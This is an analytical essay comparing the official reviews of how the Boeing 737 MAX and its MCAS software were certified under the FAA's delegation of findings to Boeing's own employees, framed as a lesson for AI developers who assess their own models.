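# Did delegated aircraft certification fail as a system, or only in Boeing's execution? The 737 MAX reviews compared, and what they imply for AI self-assessment

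## What is delegated aircraft certification, and what are the rival diagnoses?

In delegated aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, authorises private individuals and companies to make safety findings on its behalf. For a large airliner, many of the people who make those findings work for the manufacturer. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, official reviewers disagreed about whether the system itself had failed or Boeing and the FAA had carried it out badly. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers test their own models for dangerous properties and largely decide for themselves whether to release them.

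### How the FAA approves an airliner

Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. A production certificate then covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft that leaves it. The dispute over the MAX is about the type certificate.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the US Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, describes the steps. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design and applies for certification. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of regulations the design must meet, and the manufacturer submits certification plans describing the analyses, tests and inspections it intends to use to show compliance. Inspectors check that the test articles match the drawings. Engineers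 compare the evidence with the regulations, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a final board confirms that nothing on the plan is outstanding. The process usually takes five to eight years, and it took five for the MAX.

By law, the manufacturer must *show* that a design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must *find* that it does. A finding of compliance is the formal decision that a design meets a regulation. Showing compliance is the manufacturer's job whether or not the FAA delegates anything. It includes the system safety assessment, an analysis of how a system can fail, how bad each failure would be and how likely it is. The assessment rests on assumptions, for example about how pilots will react. According to the Special Committee, no regulation required manufacturers to tell the FAA their design assumptions, although in practice they passed on the critical ones. So even if the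 FAA had delegated nothing, it would still have been reviewing Boeing's own analysis of its aircraft.

Under delegation, an engineer at the manufacturer makes the finding on the FAA's behalf, reading what colleagues have produced and deciding whether it satisfies the rule. The FAA chooses how involved to be in each plan, based on the risk and its confidence in the company. Items it keeps for its own staff are called retained items. The FAA relies heavily on what the manufacturer tells it early on to judge which items are risky. In large projects, it commonly delegates items it had at first retained as it grows more comfortable with the design.

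The FAA may not let delegates approve departures from its policy or guidance, new or unproven technologies, exemptions, special conditions (rules that the FAA writes for an unusual design feature), or findings of an equivalent level of safety (which allow a design that does not meet the letter of a rule but is as safe as one that does). The Special Committee called these inherently governmental. The limits are sensible, but they work only if someone first recognises that a feature is new or unusual.

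### Delegation from 1927 to 2018

Delegation predates the FAA. According to the agency's chronology, the government appointed fifty doctors as medical examiners in 1927. The first Designated Engineering Representatives, individual engineers with authority to approve technical data, followed in 1940. The first delegation to a whole manufacturer came in 1956 and was meant for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, where the regulator was short of staff.

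The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 consolidated the modern delegation power in section 314, which let the head of the new FAA delegate certification work to private people. When Congress recodified the law in the 1990s, it moved this power to section 44702(d) of Title 49 without changing its substance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), private companies did much of the inspecting needed to certify individual aircraft as they left the factory, while the FAA generally took a more active role in certifying new types and variants.

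By the 2000s the FAA was running several overlapping schemes for delegated organisations. It replaced them with a single scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), through the rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The FAA authorises a company, called the ODA holder. A group of the company's employees, called the ODA unit, does the work, and each of them is a unit member. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, holders typically perform functions that they would otherwise have to ask the FAA to perform.

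The FAA had long supervised engineers individually. The important change was that it would now supervise the organisation and expect the organisation to supervise its people. The FAA planned to let experienced holders appoint unit members with little FAA involvement, and it did not regard unit members as its own appointees. A unit member making a finding is legally distinct from the employer and independent of it, but the employer still pays the member's salary. The rules therefore require the company to keep its other business from interfering with the unit's judgement, which is called undue pressure.

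Thirty-six parties commented on the proposal. Eleven generally supported it and fourteen opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. One commenter predicted that a "systems" approach would mean less specific technical oversight and would eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed, saying that delegated organisations already produced approvals as good as its own, that the change would free its staff for more critical work, and that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification." The commenter's objection matters because it concerned how the FAA would oversee delegated organisations, rather than delegation itself.

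Boeing moved to an ODA in 2009 and used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), near Seattle, both certified Boeing's designs and oversaw its ODA.

Congress told the FAA to expand delegation in 2012 and again, much more forcefully, in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the 2018 Act required the FAA to "delegate fully to the ODA holder each of the functions" in the holder's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety required a limit. A new ODA office was to remove existing low-risk and medium-risk limits whenever a holder asked, except where the holder's documented performance justified keeping them. The FAA now had to justify keeping work instead of justifying its delegation. The Act also ordered an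 audit of the FAA's model for deciding how many inspectors it needs, including whether the model took account of the agency's authority "to fully utilize designees."

The Act became law on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash. The FAA had certified the aircraft 19 months before the Act, so the Act cannot explain that approval, but it does show that Congress was pushing to streamline certification. After the crashes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts, lawmakers turned to overseeing certification instead, and in December 2020 they removed the "delegate fully" language.

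### How much the FAA delegates, and why

The Special Committee counted about 7,500 private designees and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the designees include independent consultants as well as company employees, and the staff count covers everyone in the service, not just its engineers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a more relevant figure from the Transportation Department's inspector general: in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure counts all tasks equally, however, so the remaining 6 per cent could in principle have included all the tasks most critical to safety.

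Defenders of delegation give two reasons for it. The first is that the FAA doesn't have the capacity to do all the work itself. Between 2013 and 2017 the service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing aircraft, 10,340 approvals for makers of parts, and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions. The Special Committee thought it "simply impossible" for the FAA's engineers to take a direct part in everything. The second reason is that engineers who build aircraft every day know the technology better than regulators who left industry years ago. The committee feared that a system fully dependent on FAA staff would fall behind.

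Money could fix a shortage of capacity but probably not a shortage of knowledge, so a critic of delegation has to address both. The FAA's unions disputed the shortage of capacity. A month before the MAX received its certificate, they sent FAA management a dissent, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2017), which called the agency's statements about its lack of resources inaccurate and warned against removing FAA engineers from the critical path of certification. Unions have an interest in their members' jobs, but this warning is harder to dismiss as hindsight because it came before the crashes.

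Canada and the European Union also delegate certification in some form, so delegation alone does not set the US system apart.

### The amended type certificate

In 2012 Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate to include the MAX, rather than seek a new one. The review of an amended certificate covers what has changed and what the changes affect, and the manufacturer does not have to prove the rest again. This practice is routine, and the certificate for Airbus's A319, A320 and A321 has been amended 43 times.

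Under the Changed Product Rule, the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts they affect, must normally meet the safety standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use older standards where the change is not significant, where it does not affect the area in question, or where meeting the new standard would be impractical or would add little safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the rule left the MAX subject to a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012.

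This diagnosis is independent of delegation. If the rule directed reviewers to look at each change too narrowly, it did so for FAA engineers and Boeing's unit members alike. Blaming the MAX's problems on the 737's age and blaming them on Boeing employees acting for the FAA are therefore separate claims, and either could be right without the other.

### The crashes and the four reviews

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March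 2019.

Four bodies examined how the 737 MAX was certified. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA chartered under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, reported in October 2019 on the certification of the flight control system. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed the Special Committee, five experts who reported in January 2020 on the FAA's certification process, including its use of delegation, and on how the agency had applied that process to the MAX. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House committee published the results of an 18-month investigation into the aircraft's design, development and certification. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which had audited the FAA's oversight of ODAs in October 2015, published a timeline of the MAX's certification in June 2020. Chao had asked the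 office for an audit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* dates her request to 19 March 2019.

The reviews disagree partly because they were not all answering the same question. Hart's panel said its recommendations did not address whether ODA was desirable in general. The House investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records but examined only Boeing's ODA. Of the reviews that began after the crashes, only the Special Committee's was asked to judge delegation across the industry, and the committee said its task was to collect and analyse information, "not find fault."

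### Principle, design and execution

There are three places where the failure could lie.

1. Failure of principle. Nobody whom a manufacturer employs should make findings about that manufacturer's aircraft, however good the surrounding rules. The remedy is to give the findings back to government staff, or to people independent of the company.
2. Failure of design. Delegation can work, but Congress and the FAA built and oversaw the US version badly. They might have given companies too much say over who joins the unit, put too few people on oversight, or required too little disclosure. The remedy is to rebuild it.
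3. Failure of execution. The system was sound and people misused it. Boeing managers hid facts or leaned on unit members, or FAA officials overruled their own engineers without good reason. The remedy is enforcement, and different managers.

A version of this argument took place at a congressional hearing in 1973, when Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves." According to the FAA's chronology, the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board replied that the problems the board had seen generally concerned "the implementation" of delegation and not the concept. That two-way split is too coarse, because "implementation" can mean either the rules that Congress and the FAA wrote or the behaviour of the people who worked under them, and those need quite different repairs.

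Saying "the system failed" rules out the view that only Boeing's conduct was at fault, but leaves open whether the speaker objects to delegation itself or to the American way of doing it. The House committee's majority staff wrote that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed and needs to be repaired." "Repaired" suggests that they meant to keep the system, so the natural reading is that its design failed. But someone who already thought delegation was corrupt could quote only "fundamentally flawed" to support that view.

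"System" can also mean either the certification rules or the practice of delegating their application. The majority staff's evidence for the flaw was that an aircraft which Boeing and the FAA both described as compliant had crashed twice within five months. This is a good argument that the rules were inadequate, but a much weaker one that delegation was at fault, since inadequate rules are inadequate no matter who applies them. Hart's panel made the narrower point that as aircraft systems grow more complex, compliance with every applicable standard does not necessarily ensure safety.

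The diagnoses can also be true together. If Boeing put undue pressure on its unit members, that was misconduct, and so a failure of execution. But anyone designing a system in which employees judge their employer's product should expect such pressure, and if the safeguards gave way the first time a company had a strong commercial reason to push, the design was poor as well. No system can withstand unlimited bad faith, however, and a company that deceives its regulator can get past government inspectors too.

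### What would tell them apart

One test is whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules. If they broke them, execution was at least partly to blame. If they followed them and still certified a dangerous aircraft, the rules were badly designed. The Special Committee found that both had followed the certification process and judged the process effective. The House staff concluded from the same claim of compliance that the process was not effective. The test must therefore also consider what the rules left out. For instance, the House staff found that in several cases Boeing's unit members had not passed important safety information to the FAA because nothing required them to. Withholding it may have been bad conduct, but the lack of a requirement to share it was a design flaw.

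Another test is whether the trouble recurs at other companies or after reform. If it was confined to Boeing and faded once the company's managers changed, the fault was probably in execution. Similar trouble at other ODA holders would suggest a fault in the system's design, particularly if it eased when Congress or the FAA changed the rules. If it persisted wherever companies' employees made the findings, despite repeated reforms and under foreign regulators too, there would be a strong case against the principle of delegation.

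Crashes are too rare to settle this question, so the evidence has to come from audits, staff surveys and defects caught in time. The general safety record is weaker evidence than delegation's defenders suppose. The Special Committee cited a fall in the air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Delegation was growing over much of that period, which counts against the idea that it is ruinous in itself. But better technology and training also lowered the rate, and the rate covers only US aviation. It therefore excludes the 346 people killed on Indonesian and Ethiopian airliners in the two MAX crashes, both of which fell within fiscal year 2019.

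The hardest question is whether FAA staff would have caught the flaw if the agency had delegated nothing. If so, delegation made a difference, and the remaining dispute is whether it is wrong in principle or was badly designed. But if FAA staff would have read the same analysis, accepted the same assumptions about pilots and applied the same rules, then taking the work away from unit members would not have prevented either crash. The certification cannot be rerun, so the best available evidence is the record of who had the authority to approve MCAS at each stage and what they knew at the time.

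Even a clear answer to the thought experiment would depend on whether we mean the engineers the FAA had in 2012 or those it might have had if it had never come to rely on industry for expertise. The Special Committee observed that FAA employees can lose touch with the latest technology, and offered this as a reason to delegate. An opponent of delegation can accept the observation and argue that delegation also contributes to the problem, because regulators lose skills when they no longer do the work.

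## How did MCAS pass certification, and who approved it?

In March 2017 the FAA certified a different version of MCAS from the one Boeing had analysed for safety. Boeing originally designed the function to work only at high speed, then extended it to low speed during flight tests in 2016 without updating the safety assessment. Meanwhile the FAA was delegating to Boeing's ODA much of the certification work it had at first kept for itself, including the work on MCAS. The reviews mostly agree about these events but describe the FAA's part in the final approval differently, which affects whether MCAS counts as a failure of delegated judgement, of the FAA's own judgement, or of both.

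### A fix for high-speed handling

The MAX had larger engines than the earlier 737 Next Generation, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. According to the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The problem appeared in the high-speed wind-up turn, which the FAA requires in certification testing. As pilots pulled back on the control column, they felt its resistance slacken, although the rules call for a smooth transition. Boeing's engineers considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software.

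Boeing already had software like MCAS on the military tanker version of its 767. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser, and they adjust the stabiliser's angle, or trim it, so that they don't have to hold the column against a constant force. MCAS instead moved the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a new use of the stabiliser that the regulations had never accounted for. It thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work out how a feature will meet the rules.

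Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because it was already flying on the tanker. The panel disagreed, citing important differences in function and implementation between the two versions. Boeing also had a commercial reason not to call MCAS new. The inspector general's June 2020 timeline (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) cites the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting. *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* (Negroni, 2020) reports that the company decided to portray MCAS as a modification of an existing system, partly because if it emphasised a new function "there may be a greater certification and training impact."

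The engineers may well have been sincere, but the minutes show that people at Boeing understood that the label had regulatory consequences. One consequence is that a manufacturer's own unit members can more easily approve a feature if the manufacturer describes it as a modification, because delegates may not approve new technologies.

The label was at least arguable. The Special Committee described MCAS in one place as an extension of the speed trim system, an older 737 function with a long safety record. In another, it called MCAS "a new software functionality" of the flight control computer. Boeing listed twelve significant changes when it applied for the certificate, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions". According to the trade publication Insurance Journal (2020), MCAS took up two lines in 482 briefing slides.

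### The extension to low speed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review used Boeing's lettered revisions of the MCAS software requirements to work out what the company had analysed and when. In Revision C, the software's table of values covered only high speeds, as on the tanker. Boeing analysed the effects of single and multiple failures for that revision. Its flight tests, which began in January 2016, then showed that with only the speed trim system to help, the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

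The 737 MAX programme's senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, according to the House committee staff. The staff concluded from their interview with Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, that when he approved the design he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that adding low-speed values therefore did not require a new assessment. A given movement of the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, which gives this reasoning some surface appeal. It also means that the software has to move the stabiliser further at low speed to get the same result, and an aircraft flying slowly is often close to the ground. In his covering letter, the panel's chairman, Christopher Hart,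 described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system."

The Special Committee was more favourable to Boeing, reporting that its analysis considered a false activation of MCAS "throughout the flight envelope", or at all the speeds and attitudes the aircraft might reach. This is hard to reconcile with an assessment that stopped at Revision C. Boeing's engineers may have considered false activation at low speeds, judged it less serious and written nothing more. But the international panel is the more reliable source on what the documents contained, because its members spent two weeks reviewing the compliance records held by Boeing, while the Special Committee worked largely from briefings and had instructions not to evaluate the aircraft technically.

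Boeing's analysis of multiple failures also had a gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only the worst combination it could think of, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not separately examine one sensor giving false readings while the other worked, which sounds milder but set off MCAS on both accident flights. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and did not submit it for certification, although European regulators had recommended submitting it.

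### One sensor and four seconds

Certification engineers grade each possible failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how unlikely the failure must be and, in practice, how much redundancy the designers build in. As a rule, a single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure. The trade publication AIN (2020) reported the inspector general's finding that Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to use one sensor because their safety analysis had not rated the risks as catastrophic.

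The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS lacked ordinary protections such as sensor voting, in which a computer compares several readings and rejects the odd one out, or limits on authority, which restrict how far a system can move a control surface. The review for the amended certificate also left out the angle-of-attack sensors that MCAS relied on, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. That review covered changes and the areas they affected, but did not cover how unchanged parts could affect a changed system.

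The grade depended on what pilots would do. The FAA and Boeing expected a malfunctioning MCAS to look to the crew like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots have a checklist and training. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow time for recognising and reacting to a malfunction, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. Manufacturers had come to use the resulting four seconds as a design assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by

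0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim after every activation, so that several false activations would be no worse than one.

The panel could find no studies to support the four seconds. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer response times, even for abnormal events they were expecting. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they were under little pressure to look for a more realistic figure. Boeing also paid too little attention in its analysis to the other flight-deck effects of a failed angle-of-attack sensor, which could distract the crew from noticing the trim.

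A related test understated the problem. To show that pilots could handle an out-of-trim aircraft, Boeing used three seconds of trim movement at the normal electric rate of 0.2 degrees per second, for a total of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, the same three seconds would have produced 0.81 degrees, 35 per cent more.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House committee staff, who concluded that Boeing never told the FAA. The session shows that the hazard grade depended on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would respond, since a failure that Boeing considered manageable after four seconds could destroy the aircraft after ten. A single session cannot establish how quickly airline pilots usually respond.

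Boeing engineers and a unit member also questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and asked in 2016 about false readings and whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. The House staff judged that Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough, and that in some cases colleagues dismissed them. At least one person with authority to act for the FAA thus knew of the weakness, but nobody passed the concerns on to the agency, as no rule required it. The FAA's own review of the MAX (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority over the trim as its first three safety issues.

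### How the probability calculation worked

For a failure with the grade "hazardous", the target was a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million, which by convention means per hour of flight. Boeing gave this grade to a false activation of MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it met the target by combining the probability that the system would fail with the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope at the time. It put the probability of being in those flight conditions at 1 in 1,000. The requirement was then

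(probability of system failure) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

and dividing both sides by 1/1,000 gives

probability of system failure ≤ 1/10,000.

The adjustment therefore allowed the system to fail a thousand times as often. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours means about one failure every three years, while a rate of 1 in 10 million hours means one in more than 3,000 years. These are the maximum rates permitted with and without the adjustment, not measurements of how often MCAS failed. A single sensor might plausibly meet the looser requirement, but engineers usually need redundancy to meet the stricter one.

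Boeing took the figure of 1 in 1,000 from an FAA flight test guide, Advisory Circular 25-7C. In the panel's view, the figure is meant to help test teams choose which conditions to fly when they evaluate an aircraft's handling, not to help prove that a system is reliable enough. Using it to help prove reliability was not standard industry practice.

The multiplication makes sense if a failure is dangerous only in rare conditions, because their rarity then reduces the risk. But on both accident flights the aircraft were climbing after take-off, as on any flight, when a false reading made MCAS respond to a high angle of attack that did not exist. MCAS could push the nose down without the aircraft being in an unusual condition, so the rarity of such conditions did not protect the passengers. Extending MCAS to low speed made the multiplication even harder to defend, because the function could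 then act during much more of an ordinary flight.

Boeing also had to consider what would happen if MCAS failed to work when needed. It classified this failure as minor and allowed it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Minor failures require no numerical analysis, and the panel could not tell whether MCAS was reliable enough for its job. The minor classification is hard to reconcile with the reason for having MCAS, since the aircraft might not have met the handling standards without it.

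### From 35 delegated plans to nearly 90 per cent

The FAA and Boeing divided the project into 93 detailed certification plans. According to the Special Committee, the FAA initially retained 58 of them and delegated 35, or 38 per cent, to Boeing's ODA. The FAA also retained 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the FAA initially delegated about 40 per cent of the certification plans. It added that letting an ODA accept certification plans did not seem widespread at the FAA, although it had not examined other ODAs exhaustively.

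Boeing's share of the plans then grew from about one-third to nearly 90 per cent in three years, according to Negroni's description of pie charts in the inspector general's timeline. Press coverage of the same office's 2021 audit gave the share as 87 per cent by 2016. These dates fit the Special Committee's chronology, in which Boeing and the FAA established the master plan in November 2013 and the FAA accepted the detailed plans in November 2016. If the total was still 93, Boeing's 87 per cent would be about 81 plans, leaving the FAA with roughly a dozen of its original 58.

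The Special Committee regarded this as the usual handover in a large project, but schedule pressure may also explain it. *Delegated to Boeing*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe that appears to reproduce a newspaper report, describes FAA technical experts who recalled managers prodding them to speed up while Boeing was nine months behind Airbus's competing A320neo. A forum post is weak evidence, and the two explanations are compatible, since managers under pressure can also be confident in a design.

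What happened to MCAS matters most for judging how much of the risk the FAA had passed to Boeing, because a count of plans cannot show this.

### Who gave the final approval?

Three accounts describe the FAA's handling of MCAS.

| Account | What the FAA did at first | What it did later | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Committee | Retained "design approval" of the flight control system, including MCAS, "through the end" of certification | Delegated the task of certifying that system after several years of review | Briefings from the FAA and Boeing |
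| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Retained the system safety documents related to MCAS | Delegated them to Boeing's ODA | Boeing's compliance records, and briefings |
| Inspector general's timeline, as Insurance Journal reported it | Reserved the right to review MCAS itself | Delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process | The inspector general's audit, including interviews with FAA staff |

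In all three accounts, the FAA first kept the work and later delegated it. Only the Special Committee's phrase "through the end" doesn't fit this sequence, but the committee's next sentence says that the FAA delegated the task after several years, which rules out the phrase's most natural reading.

The committee's sentences are consistent under either of two readings. "Design approval" may refer to the type certificate, which only the FAA can issue. The FAA issued it on 8 March 2017 and in that sense approved MCAS, but it also approved every component whose plan it had delegated on the first day, so under this reading the statement would add nothing specific about MCAS. Alternatively, the committee may have meant that the FAA retained the flight control system for most of the project and delegated it near the end. That would match the other two accounts, though the committee's wording would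 be somewhat exaggerated.

On either reading, the FAA most likely retained the MCAS safety documents at first, reviewed the flight control system for several years, and then delegated the documents to Boeing's ODA, whose unit members made the remaining findings. The FAA then certified the whole aircraft, relying partly on those findings. The date of the handover is less certain, but "several years" after 2012 and "late in the process" both suggest the second half of the project.

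The Special Committee presented the long FAA review as reassuring, but the review's value depends on which version of MCAS the FAA was reviewing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted under them, to describe the extension of MCAS to low speed. One of those documents was the preliminary safety assessment. An FAA engineer who studied them carefully could therefore have understood only a version of MCAS that Boeing had since replaced.

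AIN reported that Boeing did not give the FAA its safety risk assessments for MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, more than seven months after the redesign and only a few months before the aircraft was certified. The international panel concluded that by then it was much too late for the FAA to influence the design. FAA managers told the inspector general that such timing "isn't unusual". If they are right, the problem looks more like one of system design than of Boeing's conduct. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

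The FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing's unit members approved safety documents on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign. None of them had a documented safety analysis of the low-speed version.

### Who at the FAA knew about the low-speed change?

According to AIN's account of the inspector general's timeline, FAA flight test personnel knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving the level of airline pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. Courthouse News also reported that flight test staff knew and the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. It would therefore be wrong to say that Boeing hid the extension from the whole agency. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports the inspector general's narrower conclusion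 that Boeing failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes.

The documents support FAA engineers' claim that nobody had told them about MCAS, although after two crashes they had an obvious interest in saying so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the papers Boeing submitted would not have made FAA technical staff aware of MCAS's architecture, its inputs or the limits of its authority. Many of those papers were revisions of documents for the previous 737, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Some FAA staff also received briefings, but the panel did not have access to their contents, so it could not rule out that someone learned more there. It thought the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments.

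The flight test staff may not have fully understood MCAS either. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the final control system tests, in late 2016, used the older and less powerful version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating it. The FAA and Boeing flew the aircraft with MCAS working and with it switched off, according to the Special Committee, and FAA rules did not require them to test a mechanical failure together with a pilot's error. A test pilot could therefore know that MCAS now operated at low speed without having seen what it would do with a faulty sensor and a confused crew.

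The FAA's certification engineers were concentrating on features the agency considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the changes to the landing gear. The staff who decided on pilot training needed the information more urgently, because Boeing was asking the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to Negroni's account of the timeline, FAA certification engineers did not get a full picture of how MCAS behaved in flight until after the Lion Air crash.

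## What did the international regulators' review conclude?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing without enough oversight, though it did not object to delegation itself. It also criticised the certification process because engineers checked the aircraft one requirement at a time and could miss dangerous interactions between systems. This second criticism applies whether the engineers work for Boeing or the FAA.

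### The panel and its limits

Christopher Hart chaired the panel, whose 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Indonesia. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) mentioned working at the FAA for 14 years but said the agency had not paid for the panel work. Hart was not a certification expert and presented this as an advantage, because it meant having no attachment to the usual way of doing things.

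The FAA asked the panel to examine the flight control system, particularly MCAS, and to recommend improvements to certification. It did not ask the panel to review the whole aircraft, advise on returning the MAX to service or judge who was to blame. The members met three times in Seattle, for four weeks in total, and split into seven subgroups, one of which studied Boeing's ODA. Export controls and the confidentiality rules of the crash investigations kept some information from them. Boeing and the FAA checked the factual material before the panel submitted its work.

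The charter allowed members to make recommendations that their colleagues did not share, and Hart told the Senate that the panel "did not check or measure consensus." Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall* (2019) pointed out that some conclusions might therefore reflect only a minority's view. This caveat applies most clearly to the recommendations, which the panel described as a compilation of members' views. The panel presented its findings and its statement on delegation as the work of the whole team, though it does not seem to have voted on those either.

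### What the panel said about delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that most of the world's aviation authorities commonly delegate, because doing so lets a regulator draw on a pool of expertise. If the FAA was engaged and its oversight adequate, the panel wrote, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety." The FAA did not meet this condition with the MAX. It knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in certifying it, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on it was adequate.

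The sentence is about how much a regulator can delegate, not whether an ODA is a good way to organise the work. Hart wrote in his covering letter that the recommendations did not address whether the ODA concept was desirable, and the Senate testimony said the same of delegation in general. The panel also offered no comparison of safety records under different amounts of delegation. Its statement is the judgement of experienced regulators. Many of their own agencies delegate, so they were unlikely to condemn the practice outright.

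In the testimony, Hart went further than the panel, predicting that some form of delegation would probably become "increasingly necessary" as regulators struggled to hire and keep leading technologists. Even if he is right, the delegates need not work for the manufacturer. FlightGlobal quoted the aerospace analyst Michel Merluzeau, who envisaged independent companies that would sit between the regulator and the manufacturer and pay enough to attract experts. The manufacturer would not employ the people making the findings, but it might still influence them if it chose or paid the company.

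The panel recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in the parts of a project most critical to safety, either by retaining approvals or by overseeing the work as it happened. It gave the MCAS safety documents, which the FAA had first retained and then delegated, as an example of a safety-critical area. The panel was therefore worried about which work the FAA had delegated, but it did not propose a limit on the total.

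### Forty-five people to oversee 1,500

Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people, while the BASOO, the FAA office that oversaw it, had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The panel could not establish how experienced the other 18 engineers were, but understood that at least some might be entry-level and the senior staff would have to train them.

The ratio may overstate the imbalance, because a regulator that delegates expects its delegates to outnumber its own staff. The BASOO's workload is better evidence. Its engineers had to make the findings on retained items and audit Boeing's ODA. They covered the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787, with two technical staff per programme. The panel concluded that the shortage "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the MAX. In some cases, BASOO engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

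A shortage of this kind can also lead the FAA to delegate more. The panel recommended that the BASOO have enough experienced engineers that staffing would not limit decisions to retain work. If the FAA delegates an item because it has nobody to review it, rather than because it trusts the company's judgement, it will probably also struggle to oversee the company's work on that item. However, the panel did not establish that the FAA handed over the MCAS documents for this reason.

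The panel also found "signs of undue pressure" on Boeing's unit members, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities and a working environment that did not support the FAA's requirements. The BASOO had already interviewed unit members, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required corrective action, so the FAA's oversight had been able to detect the problem at least once. But the panel did not describe the pressure or, as Claims Journal noted, say whether it had affected MCAS. The panel advised the FAA to search the BASOO's ten years of corrective action records for recurring problems.

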